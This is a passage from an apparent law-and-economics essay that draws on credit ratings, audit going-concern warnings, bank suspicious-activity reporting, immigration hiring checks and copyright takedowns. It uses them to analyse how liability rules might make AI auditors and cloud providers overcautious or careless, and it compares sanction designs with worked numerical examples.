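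An agency's most important task is to rank companies correctly by risk, and deHaan found that the agencies did this better after the crisis than before. Before the crisis, 27.1% of the bonds that defaulted had carried an investment-grade rating a year earlier. None of the bonds that defaulted during or after the crisis had. After the crisis, false warnings were also less common, ratings were at least as stable, and the agencies gave earlier notice of defaults.

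Banks nevertheless paid less attention to ratings when they set interest rates on loans, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to the borrower's rating. deHaan attributes this to the mortgage failures, which had damaged the agencies' reputation for their other ratings. Consistent with this, reliance on ratings began to recover in the later years, and it fell less for Fitch, which had played a smaller part in the mortgage losses.

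The two studies contradict each other on false warnings. The choice of sample doesn't explain this, because deHaan found that false warnings declined after the crisis even when looking only at announcements. deHaan's broader set of tests makes it hard to argue that ratings became less accurate overall. But most of those tests found that ratings were lower for companies with similar characteristics, so the agencies probably did become stricter, though it is disputed whether they became too strict.

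Damaged reputation does not obviously explain why Dimitrov and colleagues found the largest changes in industries where Fitch had few customers. deHaan also accepts that it is hard to establish why markets used ratings less.

### Simple and complex companies

A later study helps to explain the conflicting results. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2023), in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, examined 1,180 downgrades between January 2003 and May 2014. They treated the crisis as a separate period because downgrades move prices much more in a crisis. They also separated companies that are simple to analyse from complex ones, using three measures: whether the company was a financial firm, how many lines of business it had, and how many places it operated in.

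| Average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade | Simple companies | Complex companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 0.50% to 0.53% | 0.46% to 0.52% |
| During the crisis | 0.96% to 2.11% | 1.43% to 2.33% |
| After the Dodd-Frank Act | 0.73% to 0.96% | 0.10% to 0.31% |

The ranges cover the three ways of measuring complexity. Downgrades of simple companies were more informative after the Act than in the years before the crisis. For complex companies the averages fell, but Jankowitsch and colleagues found no significant change after adjusting for other factors.

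The "before" period in Dimitrov and colleagues' study includes the whole crisis, which would make later reactions look weak by comparison. This probably accounts for part of the decline they found. Jankowitsch and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Toscano that found that ratings were more informative after the Act.

They attribute the gap between simple and complex companies to the cost of investigating. A stronger incentive to be accurate makes an agency do more research when research is cheap, but the incentive may still be too small to have any effect when research is expensive. The AI auditor that would spend no more than $980,000 on an investigation costing $5 million was in a similar position.

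However, besides raising liability, the Act required federal agencies to stop using credit ratings in their rules. Those rules had guaranteed demand for ratings regardless of their quality. Insurers and mutual funds still had reasons to hold highly rated bonds, and ratings improved mainly for bonds that those investors held little of. This suggests that removing the guaranteed demand was at least partly responsible for the improvement. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, adds that making rating agencies easier to sue had only a limited effect in practice.

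S&P's ratings of US state governments also cast doubt on the idea that rating agencies became more cautious in general. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that these ratings were higher and more stable after the Act, with fewer downgrades and more upgrades. If fear of lawsuits had made S&P more cautious in all its ratings, its state ratings should have fallen too.

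Stricter ratings may have discouraged companies from borrowing and investing. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, compared low-rated companies, for which a further downgrade would be very expensive, with similar unrated companies. After the Act, the low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less than the unrated ones. Arthur and Rabarison attribute this to fear of downgrades that a company's finances did not justify. If they are right, companies gave up some worthwhile investments, which is over-deterrence. But if deHaan is right that ratings became more accurate, some of the lost investment may have been too risky to be worth making.

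### Auditors' warnings that a client may fail

Financial auditors face a similar choice between two errors. A US auditor must include a warning, called a going-concern opinion, in its report if it has substantial doubt about whether a client can stay in business over the next year. Investors may sue the auditor if the client fails without a warning. An auditor that warns about a client that then survives may lose that client, but is unlikely to be sued.

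Carson and colleagues' review of the research, *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (2013), reports that 80% to 90% of clients that receive the warning survive the year. It also reports that 40% to 50% of US companies that went bankrupt had received no warning. The high survival rate does not show that auditors warn too often, because a 15% chance of failing within a year is alarming for a listed company and investors would want to know about it. A warning can also cause the failure it predicts by frightening lenders away.

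Auditors seem to warn less when they have less to fear from lawsuits. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for investors to sue them. In *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001), Geiger and Raghunandan compared companies that went bankrupt before and after the law and found that auditors were less likely to have warned about the later ones. The strong economy of the late 1990s may also have made auditors more optimistic. The study covered only companies that failed, so it could not show how many unnecessary warnings auditors also stopped giving.

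An auditor can also protect itself by dropping a risky client. In *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* (1997), Krishnan and Krishnan compared clients whose auditors had resigned with clients that had dismissed their auditors, and found that the auditors who resigned faced a higher risk of lawsuits. This shows that auditors consider this risk, but the study doesn't measure how many more clients they would drop if liability rose. A listed company that loses its auditor must find another, which may be a small firm with fewer assets to lose.

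Higher liability can improve an audit too. When a US company first sells shares to the public, its auditor is liable as an expert under section 11, the provision that the rating agencies refused to accept. In later years, investors have to meet a tougher standard to sue. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg compared audits under the two regimes in *Litigation Risk, Audit Quality, and Audit Fees* (2008). Accounts audited for the share sale were more conservative, and the auditors charged more. Venkataraman and colleagues interpret this as better auditing. However, the underwriters and lawyers who also check a company before it sells shares may explain some of the difference, and conservative accounts are not always more accurate.

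The higher fees show that auditors accept strict duties in return for more pay. They price the risk into each engagement, as in Hamdani's market approach, and companies continue to sell shares. The rating agencies, which had no separate fee for consenting, refused to consent.

Less liability does not always make auditors careless. British audit firms gained the right to become limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal assets when somebody sues the firm. Lennox and Li, in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability* (2012), found no evidence that audit quality fell at the firms that switched. The firms could still lose their assets and reputations, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if auditors had nothing at stake.

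### How far the evidence applies to AI audits

Like financial auditors and credit-rating agencies, AI auditors certify, so the consequences of a bad report depend on who relies on it. The client also often pays, which is why the same rating agencies could be too lenient about mortgages before 2008 and then be accused of excessive strictness two years later. The difference came from the penalties they expected and from public anger, as the two conditions for approval described earlier would predict.

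Langenbucher notes that established accounting firms now sell AI audits alongside small new specialists. The evidence that liability makes auditors cautious probably applies better to the accounting firms, which are larger and have more to lose.

Outside lawyers and consultants who review whether a company is obeying the law may be a closer comparison for many AI auditors. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), find that these reviewers rarely face lawsuits, even after enormous failures. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, and the documents that could prove it are inside the company, whose managers don't want them used in court. Managers can say they relied on respected experts, who can say in turn that they relied on what the managers told them. Eckstein and Shapira add that it is much harder for outsiders to learn what went wrong, and who was to blame, in a compliance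 review than in a financial audit. An AI auditor with so little risk of being sued would have little reason to be overcautious.

Financial auditors can also defend themselves by showing that they followed settled standards, which AI auditors still lack. The results for simple and complex companies suggest that liability may do more to improve the routine parts of an AI audit, such as checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, than to improve the judgment about whether the model is safe.

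Failures are also easier to observe in finance. Defaults and bankruptcies are public and dated, and companies with poor ratings usually continue to operate, so researchers can count how many survive. If an auditor keeps an AI model off the market, researchers can't observe whether it would have caused an accident, and serious accidents may be too rare to reveal much about any single auditor. Suppose a careful auditor approves only models with a 2% chance of a serious accident, while a careless one approves models with a 10% chance. After five approvals each, the careful auditor has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 59% chance, so a regulator could easily mistake one for the other. Even with more than 26,000 rating announcements to study, researchers could not agree on whether the rating agencies had become too strict.

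The agencies' history suggests how much experience matters. By the time of the crisis, they had been rating companies for over 100 years and mortgage securities for about ten. deHaan found that their company ratings held up while their mortgage ratings collapsed, even though the same agencies issued both and were paid the same way. Mortgage securities were also harder for outsiders to examine, and often only one agency rated them, which made it easier for sellers to shop for a good rating. AI audits currently have more in common with the mortgage ratings than with the company ratings.

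## Evidence from banks, employers and online platforms

Banks, employers and online platforms decide who gets an account, a job or an audience, whereas auditors and rating agencies mostly certify. The law also often requires banks to report on their customers. A cloud provider that had to cut off or report dangerous customers would be in a similar position.

### How heavier fines can make reports less useful

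US banks help the government catch money launderers, who hide the proceeds of crime or move money to pay for crimes such as terrorism. Since 1996 banks have had to file a "suspicious activity report" on any transaction that looks suspicious. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn exactly what to avoid. Regulators can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but they do not fine it for reporting an innocent one. One false report named Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

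Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argues that if the fines are too high, banks will report so much that their reports become useless. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. It checks each one for warning signs, and the check is right 90% of the time. The bank therefore sees warning signs on 90 of the laundering transfers and 90 of the 900 innocent ones. The other 820 look clean, although 10 of them are laundering.

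The bank can report a transfer, but a short form cannot convey exactly how suspicious the transfer is. The government can therefore only distinguish reported transfers from unreported ones, and it investigates harder in the group where laundering is more likely. This example assumes, for simplicity, that the government's chance of discovering the truth about a transfer equals the share of transfers in the same group that are laundering.

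| What the bank reports | Share of reported transfers that are laundering | Laundering transfers that the government discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10 |
| The 180 transfers with warning signs | 50% | 45 |
| All 1,000 transfers | 10% | 10 |

If a bank reports every transaction, the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none, and the bank has wasted money on checking and filing.

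The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose a report costs the bank $50 to file. A transfer that looks clean has about a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and if it is, the government has about a 1.2% chance of discovering it without a report. The bank's risk of a fine is therefore about 1 in 6,700. If the fine is below $336,000, risking it is cheaper for the bank than filing a report. If the fine is higher, the bank reports all 820 transfers that look clean.

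A fine can also be too low. If each check costs the bank $10, the fine has to be at least about $17,000 for the bank to check its transfers and report the suspicious ones. Any fine between $17,000 and $336,000 gives the right result. This departs from Becker's argument for very large fines, because the bank is an informant rather than the criminal, and a very large fine makes it a worse informant.

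The model also implies that fines should fall when the crime becomes more harmful. If laundering did 50% more harm, the government would investigate 50% harder and find more of the laundering that banks had missed. The bank would then start reporting everything once the fine passed $224,000. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government both investigated harder and raised fines, which Takáts thinks may have been a mistake.

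Takáts suggests lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks with a good reporting record, or a charge for each report. A $50 charge would double the cost of a report, so the fine could rise to $672,000 before the bank reported everything. Sometimes only a charge will work, for example if each check cost the bank $400. It would then take a fine of $373,000 to make the bank check, but without a charge, any fine above $336,000 would make it report everything. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, since the charge is meant only to discourage pointless reports.

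### Do American banks report too much?

The US figures up to 2004 fit the model. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, imposed fines for failure to report totalling $0.1 million in 2002, $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that financial institutions increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to stay out of trouble, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

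These are a few national trends over less than a decade, so they are weak evidence of cause and effect. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. Reports can also help convict people of fraud or tax evasion, and those convictions would not appear in the figures for laundering prosecutions. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence that banks were filing defensively, though it gives no estimate of how many reports were useless.

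Fines and reports have both grown since then. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that the agency imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties that year and that suspicious activity reports had risen from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million.

Banks say that the authorities ignore most of the suspicious activity reports they file. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed banks for *Getting to Effectiveness*. The American Action Forum reports that the banks in the survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that kept records of law enforcement inquiries, the median bank received a follow-up on 4% of its reports.

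These banks filed only about one report for every 25 alerts, so they were far from reporting everything. The 4% follow-up figure also understates how much the authorities use the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Government users and systems ran more than 63 million searches of FinCEN's data in 2025. About 12% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened that year began with a filing from a bank or another business, usually a suspicious activity report.

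FinCEN also notes that in 89% of those investigations the main suspect was the subject of at least one filing, but investigators may already have known what the filing contained. In FinCEN's survey of its database users, 91% said the data revealed something they hadn't known. The response rate was low, however, and people who find the database useful were probably more likely to respond. In 2024 GAO called for a consistent way to track what the whole system achieves, because without one it is hard to say whether the last million reports were worth filing.

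Some critics of the system also cite figures on cash transaction reports, which have little to do with fear of fines because banks must file one for every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) counted roughly 167 million of these reports over ten years, and RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) notes that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. The government set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. If it had risen with inflation, it would have reached $72,880 by 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. A reporting threshold for AI based on computing power could go out of date much faster.

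### Two studies of Italian banks

Italy provides a better test because the financial intelligence unit that receives banks' reports rates how serious each one is. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used these ratings to study 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them. If the inspected banks responded by reporting indiscriminately, they should have sent in more low-quality reports.

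Gara and colleagues compared the change in each inspected bank's reporting with the change at similar banks that inspectors had not visited. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%. The authority rated about half of the additional reports as high-risk, the same proportion as among reports in general. The effect came from inspections that led to disciplinary action, such as a letter of reprimand or a fine, and banks barely responded to inspections that had no consequences.

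Italian banks rate the risk of each report themselves, and after an inspection they filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk but only 7% more that they rated low-risk. They may have become better at spotting serious cases, or they may have wanted to look more diligent. The authority's ratings support the second explanation, since they showed no significant rise in the share of serious cases.

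The inspectors did not choose banks at random, so the comparison is reliable only if it adjusts adequately for the differences between them. The result is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive. Italian banks in 2012 had apparently not reached that point. But the authority also received more low-risk reports, which it still had to read.

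dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012. Italy had just asked banks to use their own judgement about risk instead of following standard criteria, partly in order to reduce false alarms. The study concludes that false alarms probably increased, while banks missed fewer real cases. It infers the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, because nobody can count the laundering that went unnoticed. If the inference is right, the additional false alarms may have been worth it.

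Both studies cite Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden's earlier comparison of what happened when the Netherlands and the United States made the same change. Dutch reports became more informative, while American banks only sent more of them. Unger and van Waarden attribute the difference to the Dutch preference for educating banks and the American preference for harsh sanctions. This is what Takáts would predict, though the comparison covers only two countries.

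### Closing accounts instead of reporting on them

In Takáts's model, the bank has to process every transfer, but a real bank can also close the customer's account. Suppose a small business earns its bank $300 a year before reporting costs, but triggers ten reports a year that cost $50 each. The bank loses $200 a year on the account, so it closes the account even if it believes the customer is honest. The charge Takáts proposes, at $50 per report, would raise the loss to $700. A charge intended to reduce false reports could therefore cause more honest customers to lose their accounts.

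Huang describes two harms that a bank has no reason to consider when it turns customers away. Launderers refused by a large bank may move to a smaller money-transfer firm, so the refusal relocates the crime without preventing it. Banks that refuse undocumented immigrants also leave them without basic financial services, which contributes to poverty. The number of closed accounts alone is not enough to tell whether banks are too cautious, because some of those customers are criminals and banks close other accounts for ordinary commercial reasons.

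An honest customer could in principle pay the bank to keep the account open. Hamdani's market approach relies on this kind of bargain, but Huang gives an example in which such bargaining makes things worse. An auditor has two clients, one honest and one fraudulent, and cannot tell them apart. The honest firm gains 500 from selling its shares to the public, while the fraudulent firm gains 1,000 and causes 800 of harm. Light scrutiny catches the fraud half the time and heavy scrutiny three-quarters of the time, but heavy scrutiny costs everyone more.

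| Scrutiny | Auditor's costs, including expected liability | Net result for society |
|---|---|---|
| None for either firm | 800 | –300 |
| Light for both | 500 | –120 |
| Heavy for both | 420 | –140 |
| Each firm buys the level it wants | Covered by the firms' payments | –410 |

An auditor that ignores its clients' costs chooses heavy scrutiny, although light scrutiny is better for society. If clients can pay for the level they want, the honest firm buys light scrutiny and the fraudulent firm pays extra for none. This is worse than giving both firms the same level of scrutiny, even none. A bank or cloud provider should likewise be suspicious of a customer who offers a lot of money to avoid its checks.

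Banks' refusals can also affect people who are not their customers. In 2021 the website OnlyFans, on which many performers sell sexual content, announced a ban on pornography and blamed the banks. Spier and Van Loo explain that banks had begun refusing to process payments for some adult sites because they worried about underage performers. OnlyFans performers had no dealings with those banks and no way to offer them better evidence. OnlyFans dropped the ban within a week, after a public outcry.

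### Why detection matters more for those who must block

Huang's result about penalties and detection, mentioned at the start, matters when a government chooses between a duty to refuse service and a duty to report. In the table's invented example, a state halves its chance of catching a wrongdoer and doubles the penalty. An intermediary that fails to stop or report the wrongdoer pays $100,000, but only if the state catches them.

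| | 40% chance of detection, $1 million penalty | 20% chance of detection, $2 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer's expected penalty | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Intermediary's expected liability | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Increase in the wrongdoer's expected penalty if the intermediary reports it | $600,000 | $1.6 million |

The wrongdoer faces the same expected penalty in both columns. Suppose an intermediary with a duty to block would have to spend $30,000 on checks to stop one more wrongdoer. It spends the money when detection is 40% but not when detection is 20%. The doubled penalty doesn't change its decision, because a blocked wrongdoer never pays it.

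The effect on an intermediary with a duty to report is less certain, because the larger penalty gives wrongdoers more reason to avoid an intermediary that reports them. When they avoid it, its risk falls. But if they just switch to a competitor, society is no safer.

A government that relies on cloud providers to block dangerous customers would do better to spend money on detecting misuse than to announce enormous penalties for it.

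### Employers and foreign-looking applicants

The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 required US employers to check that new workers had permission to work in the country, and introduced civil and criminal penalties for knowingly hiring someone without it. Critics feared that employers would protect themselves by avoiding anyone who looked or sounded foreign.

The penalty would not have to be large to have this effect. Suppose an employer thinks that hiring an applicant with an accent carries a 1% chance of a $2,000 fine. The expected fine is $20, but if an equally good applicant without an accent is available, the employer can avoid the risk at no loss to itself, while the rejected applicant loses a job. Yale was in a similar position when it blocked Napster, because it lost almost nothing by doing so.

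Congress anticipated that the penalties might cause discrimination, so it included protections against it in the Act and told GAO, its audit agency, to report on the question each year for three years. The last of these reports, *Immigration Reform* (1990), found that the law had reduced illegal immigration and had not unnecessarily burdened employers, but that it had led to widespread discrimination against people who were entitled to work.

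GAO relied heavily on a national survey that asked employers how the law had changed their hiring. The survey could have understated discrimination, because some employers would not admit to it, or overstated the law's effect, because others may have blamed the law for something they already did. The law also applied nationwide, so GAO had no comparable group of exempt employers to show how hiring would have changed without it. The survey is therefore better evidence that employers discriminated than of how much of the discrimination the law caused.

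GAO's two main findings are compatible. The burden on employers was small partly because they could avoid the risk by hiring someone else, which harmed the applicants they passed over. A regulator that asked only employers about the law's burden would have concluded that the law was working well.

Unlike the rules for banks described above, a duty not to discriminate gives employers a reason to care about wrongful refusals. But people have to know about a right to use it. According to GAO's testimony, a bill Congress considered in 1990 would have opened regional offices to enforce the protections and paid for a campaign to tell employers and the public about them. There is no similar duty towards AI developers, and one would be hard to write because a cloud provider can have many legitimate reasons for refusing a customer.

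### Copyright complaints

Online platforms usually act after someone complains. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can ask a platform to remove material that infringes its rights, and a platform that complies promptly is protected from liability. The platform earns very little from any one video or post, so it has a strong incentive to remove the material without checking whether the complaint is valid.

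The person who complains may not check either. Large copyright owners use software to find copies of their work and send removal requests in bulk. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield found in a 2016 study that many automated requests were of doubtful validity. A doubtful request does not always lead to a wrongful removal, because the platform may reject it or the material may infringe anyway. But the study shows that a platform that complies with every request will remove some lawful material.

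Huang proposes making copyright owners pay for their mistakes, for example by holding them strictly liable for wrongful takedown requests or charging a fee for each request. The fee would work like Takáts's charge for bank reports, with the advantage that copyright owners cannot respond by closing the uploader's account, as banks can with a customer's. But a high fee would discourage small copyright owners with genuine complaints. A photographer who loses $20 from an infringing copy would not pay $25 to have it removed.

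### Are fears of a chilling effect exaggerated?

Spier and Van Loo think courts and legislators have worried too much about the effects of liability on innovation and access to platforms. Platforms earn advertising revenue from whatever holds people's attention, so they can profit from harmful content, and they lose money if they remove users too freely. They can also monitor much more cheaply than in the 1990s. Amazon says an automated system stops bad sellers before they list a product, and Facebook disables more than a billion accounts a year.

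On innovation, Spier and Van Loo cite research on manufacturers. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies facing low to moderate liability spent more on research as their liability rose, perhaps to find safer designs, but that very high liability reduced this spending. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found fewer new patents for medical devices where US states had capped damages for pain and suffering. The decline was largest in fields where patients often sued, such as surgery, apparently because doctors there had wanted devices that would help them avoid lawsuits. Spier and Van Loo conclude that the evidence is mixed but that liability may encourage innovation overall.

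That conclusion is harder to apply to intermediaries, because a manufacturer that invents a safer product keeps the profits from it, while an auditor or cloud provider gets only a small part of what a new AI model is worth. Another of Galasso and Luo's studies, on lawsuits against medical implant makers and the wealthy companies that supplied them, is closer to a cloud provider's situation. Patenting fell among the implant makers but not among their suppliers. This suggests that suing a supplier can mostly hurt the smaller companies that depend on it, although the lawsuits also named some of the implant makers.

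Spier and Van Loo consider the worry about access legitimate. They would address it by choosing negligence over strict liability, by reducing damages to reflect a platform's benefits to others, or by requiring notice and an appeal before a platform removes someone. They argue that blanket immunity protects access to the detriment of people harmed by defamation, dangerous products or sexual images posted without their consent.

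Negligence may help less than they hope. Grimmelmann and Zhang argue that platforms can remove too much under either rule, and the auditor that tested for twelve weeks did so under a negligence rule with a vague standard. Monitoring can also be cheap but inaccurate. If Facebook disabled a billion accounts and was wrong about one in a thousand, it would have disabled a million by mistake. Its profits might not suffer much, because each of those users is worth little to it.

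Their case against blanket immunity is stronger for a platform that earns money by recommending harmful material to users than for a bank that processes a payment for a small fee.

Badly designed liability can also lead a platform to stop looking for problems. In the 1990s, US courts put a lot of weight on whether an online service edited what its users posted. CompuServe did not edit posts and escaped liability for a user's statements. Prodigy did, and a court treated it as a publisher. Spier and Van Loo object that this approach punishes a service for taking precautions. They would have courts ask instead what the service could reasonably have done. A cloud provider that became liable only because it monitored its customers would have the same reason to stop monitoring them.

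### Who bears the false alarms

Mistakes mainly harm the bank customer, the job applicant or the person who posted the video, and some of them can respond more easily than others. US law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so an innocent customer cannot correct the report. Customers do learn when a bank closes their account, but often not why. A job applicant may suspect discrimination without being able to prove it, since employers reject most applicants anyway.

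Copyright law does better by requiring a platform to notify the person who posted the material, who can dispute the removal and may get the material restored. But a dispute takes time and can lead to a lawsuit from the copyright owner. If a video is worth $100 to the person who posted it and a dispute would cost them $200 in time and legal risk, they will give up even when the complaint was plainly wrong. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor measure of the number of mistaken removals.

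A large AI developer is in a much stronger position than these people. If its cloud provider cut it off by mistake, it would know immediately, and it would have a great deal of money at stake and lawyers to contest the decision. The provider would also lose an important customer. A student or a small company is more like the customer whose bank closes an unprofitable account. If new duties to identify customers made them not worth serving, a provider could turn them away and lose little revenue, and few of them would complain. False reports could harm even a large developer, because a developer cannot correct a report it doesn't know about.

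## Choosing the liability rule and the size of the sanction

Banks and employers turned away honest people because doing so cost them little and protected them from fines. A legislature that wants AI auditors to do better can change the size of the sanction, the conduct that triggers it, or both. In the earlier example, a release is worth $100 million, the auditor earns $1 million if it approves, and an accident would do $1 billion of harm. The auditor should approve whenever the risk of an accident is below 10%, but if it has to pay for all of the harm, it will approve only when the risk is below 0.1%.

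### Shrinking the sanction

The simplest correction is to keep strict liability and reduce the sanction. The auditor gets 1% of the benefit (f/B), so it should pay 1% of the harm. The sanction is then H × f/B, or $10 million. At that level, the auditor approves at risks of up to 10%. If investigators trace only one accident in five to the auditor, the sanction must be $50 million.

Suppose the same auditor, for the same $1 million fee, reviews a second release that is worth only $20 million and could cause the same accident. The auditor should approve it only if the risk of an accident is at most 2%, but with a $10 million sanction it still approves at risks up to 10%. At a 6% risk, signing brings the auditor an expected gain of $400,000 and causes an expected net loss to society of $40 million. If the fee were 1% of each release's value, the auditor would earn $200,000 from the second release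 and approve only at risks up to 2%.

Hamdani thinks scaled-down penalties work only for intermediaries that lose income with each refusal, such as auction sites, because a company on a fixed fee loses no income by refusing and would over-comply however small the penalty.

A fee that rises with the benefit is hard to arrange for AI. The auditor could charge a percentage of the developer's revenue, but revenue doesn't include what users gain. If a free model is worth $100 million and brings in $15 million, a 1% fee is $150,000 and the auditor's limit falls to 1.5%.

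Scaling the sanction also removes much of strict liability's simplicity, because whoever sets the sanction must know what the release is worth to everyone. If a regulator values the release at $50 million when it is worth $100 million, the regulator sets the sanction at $20 million and the auditor stops at 5%.

The cost of checking is a further problem. In Hamdani's example of the company that hosts photographs, a host that receives 10% of the website's revenue prefers the more accurate screening method as long as the penalty is below 200 per infringing photograph. But on the same figures, the host would do better not to screen, because it would pay the whole cost of screening for a tenth of the benefit. It chooses the right method if it also pays only a tenth of the screening cost and the penalty is 100, a tenth of the harm.

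The AI auditor has the same problem. At a 2% risk, the $5 million investigation described earlier, which would reveal any hidden flaw, is worth $18 million to society but only $180,000 to an auditor facing a $10 million sanction. The auditor therefore signs without investigating. The release produces a net benefit of $80 million, compared with $93 million if the auditor had investigated, but this is still much better than the refusal that full liability would produce. The auditor would investigate if the developer paid 99% of the investigation's cost.

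### Full liability with higher fees

Alternatively, the law could leave the sanction at $1 billion and let auditors raise their fees to cover it. The court would then need to know only the size of the harm, but auditors would need to know how risky each client is. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that if clients differ in their intentions, higher fees may drive out only the law-abiding ones.

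Suppose ten developers each want to release a model. Eight are safe, with a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, and two are dangerous, with an 11% chance. Auditors cannot tell them apart, and competition keeps the fee at $1 million plus the expected sanction. If all ten apply, the average risk is 3% and the fee is $31 million. If only the dangerous ones apply, the fee is $111 million.

Langenbucher lists three outcomes that Hamdani's article identifies. In this example, the developers' earnings determine which one occurs.

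| Outcome | Each safe developer earns | Each dangerous developer earns | Final fee | Who releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability has no effect on the market | $60 million | $60 million | $31 million | All ten |
| Only safe developers leave | $25 million | $120 million | $111 million | The two dangerous ones |
| The market collapses | $25 million | $60 million | None covers the auditor's risk | Nobody |

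In the second case, each dangerous developer earns $120 million, enough to pay for the $110 million of harm its release is expected to do. That release would be acceptable if all the earnings were a gain to society, but if $90 million comes from taking customers from careful rivals, the release adds only $30 million of value. Securities fraud is similar, because the fraudster's profit is a loss to investors.

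In Hua and Spier's model, a higher price can drive out the harmful firm without driving out the safe one only if harmful firms value the service less than safe firms do.

Hamdani adds that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients. If a $3 million test could distinguish the two types of developer, auditors could charge $14 million to those that passed and at least $111 million to everyone else. All the safe developers would stay, and the dangerous ones would leave unless they earned $120 million. Full liability therefore depends on good tests and on auditors that can pay $1 billion.

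### A percentage of the damages or a multiple of the fee

The legal scholars Frank Partnoy and John Coffee have proposed compromises for financial gatekeepers. Under Partnoy's 2001 proposal, an auditor, underwriter or law firm would be strictly liable for a percentage of whatever its client paid in a securities fraud case. The gatekeeper would agree to the percentage in advance and publish it. The law would set a minimum, such as the amount of the fee or 1% to 5% of the damages. The gatekeeper would have to pay even if it had been careful, so nobody would need to litigate whether it had been.

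*Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes Coffee's version, which sets liability at a multiple, for example ten times, of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper recently received from the client. Coffee feared that liability set as a percentage of the fall in a company's market value could bankrupt a gatekeeper, since 10% of a $50 billion fall is $5 billion.

Coffee also doubted that gatekeepers would agree to high percentages. Only four large accounting firms were left, and they might all offer the legal minimum. Investors might ignore the percentage during a bubble, and managers might prefer a gatekeeper with little at stake because it would more readily accept risky practices.

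Partnoy gives the point about managers as the main reason for a legal minimum. On bankruptcy, he replies that companies settle for far less than the fall in their market value. From 2000 to 2002, the average securities class action settlement each year was between $14.7 million and $24.3 million, excluding one settlement of $3.5 billion. The average audit fee was about $1.3 million, so Coffee's multiple would have produced an average liability of about $13 million. The two proposals therefore differ mostly in which cases are expensive for the gatekeeper.

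In the AI example, 1% of the damages and ten times the fee both come to $10 million. The table shows the highest risk the auditor would approve as the figures change, assuming the developer can pay for the accident in full.

| Value of release | Harm from accident | Auditor's fee | Right limit | Limit with 1% of damages | Limit with ten times the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 billion | $1 million | 10% | 10% | 10% |
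| $100 million | $50 million | $1 million | Any risk | Any risk | 10% |
| $100 million | $10 billion | $1 million | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| $20 million | $1 billion | $1 million | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| $20 million | $1 billion | $0.2 million | 2% | 2% | 10% |

A multiple of ten always gives a limit of 10%, because the sanction is proportional to the fee. Partnoy mainly objects that such a rule makes gatekeepers too careful about small frauds and not careful enough about large ones, as the second and third rows show. The objection is weaker for very small frauds if the multiple is only a cap, since the gatekeeper would then never owe more than the harm. Partnoy describes the multiple as a floor in one place and a cap in another.

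The multiple is also harder to calculate, because a court would have to decide whether "revenue" includes consulting work. Companies in one survey paid their auditors more than twice as much for consulting as for the audit.

Partnoy also objects that under Coffee's rule a gatekeeper cannot protect itself from a client it distrusts by charging more, because a higher fee raises its liability. This is partly an advantage, because a developer whose model carries a 12% risk could not buy a signature at any price under Coffee's rule, whereas under the 1% rule any fee above $1.2 million would be enough.

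Partnoy applies the percentage to the damages the client actually pays, which is a bigger flaw for AI than for accounting. A developer with $400 million in assets could pay only $400 million toward a $1 billion accident. An auditor with a 1% share and a $1 million fee would then owe $4 million, so it would approve risks of up to 25%. The auditor's sanction would therefore be smaller when the developer's own liability had failed. An AI version should apply the percentage to the full harm instead. The minimum percentage should also be set carefully, because a 5% share of the full $1 billion would lead the same auditor to reject any risk above 2%.

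### Negligence and detailed rules

Under a negligence rule, fear of liability gives an auditor no reason to refuse a release with a 2% risk if the court accepts that a careful auditor could approve it. Hamdani argues for negligence on the ground that the court weighs the costs and benefits, so the gap between the intermediary's incentives and its client's no longer matters.

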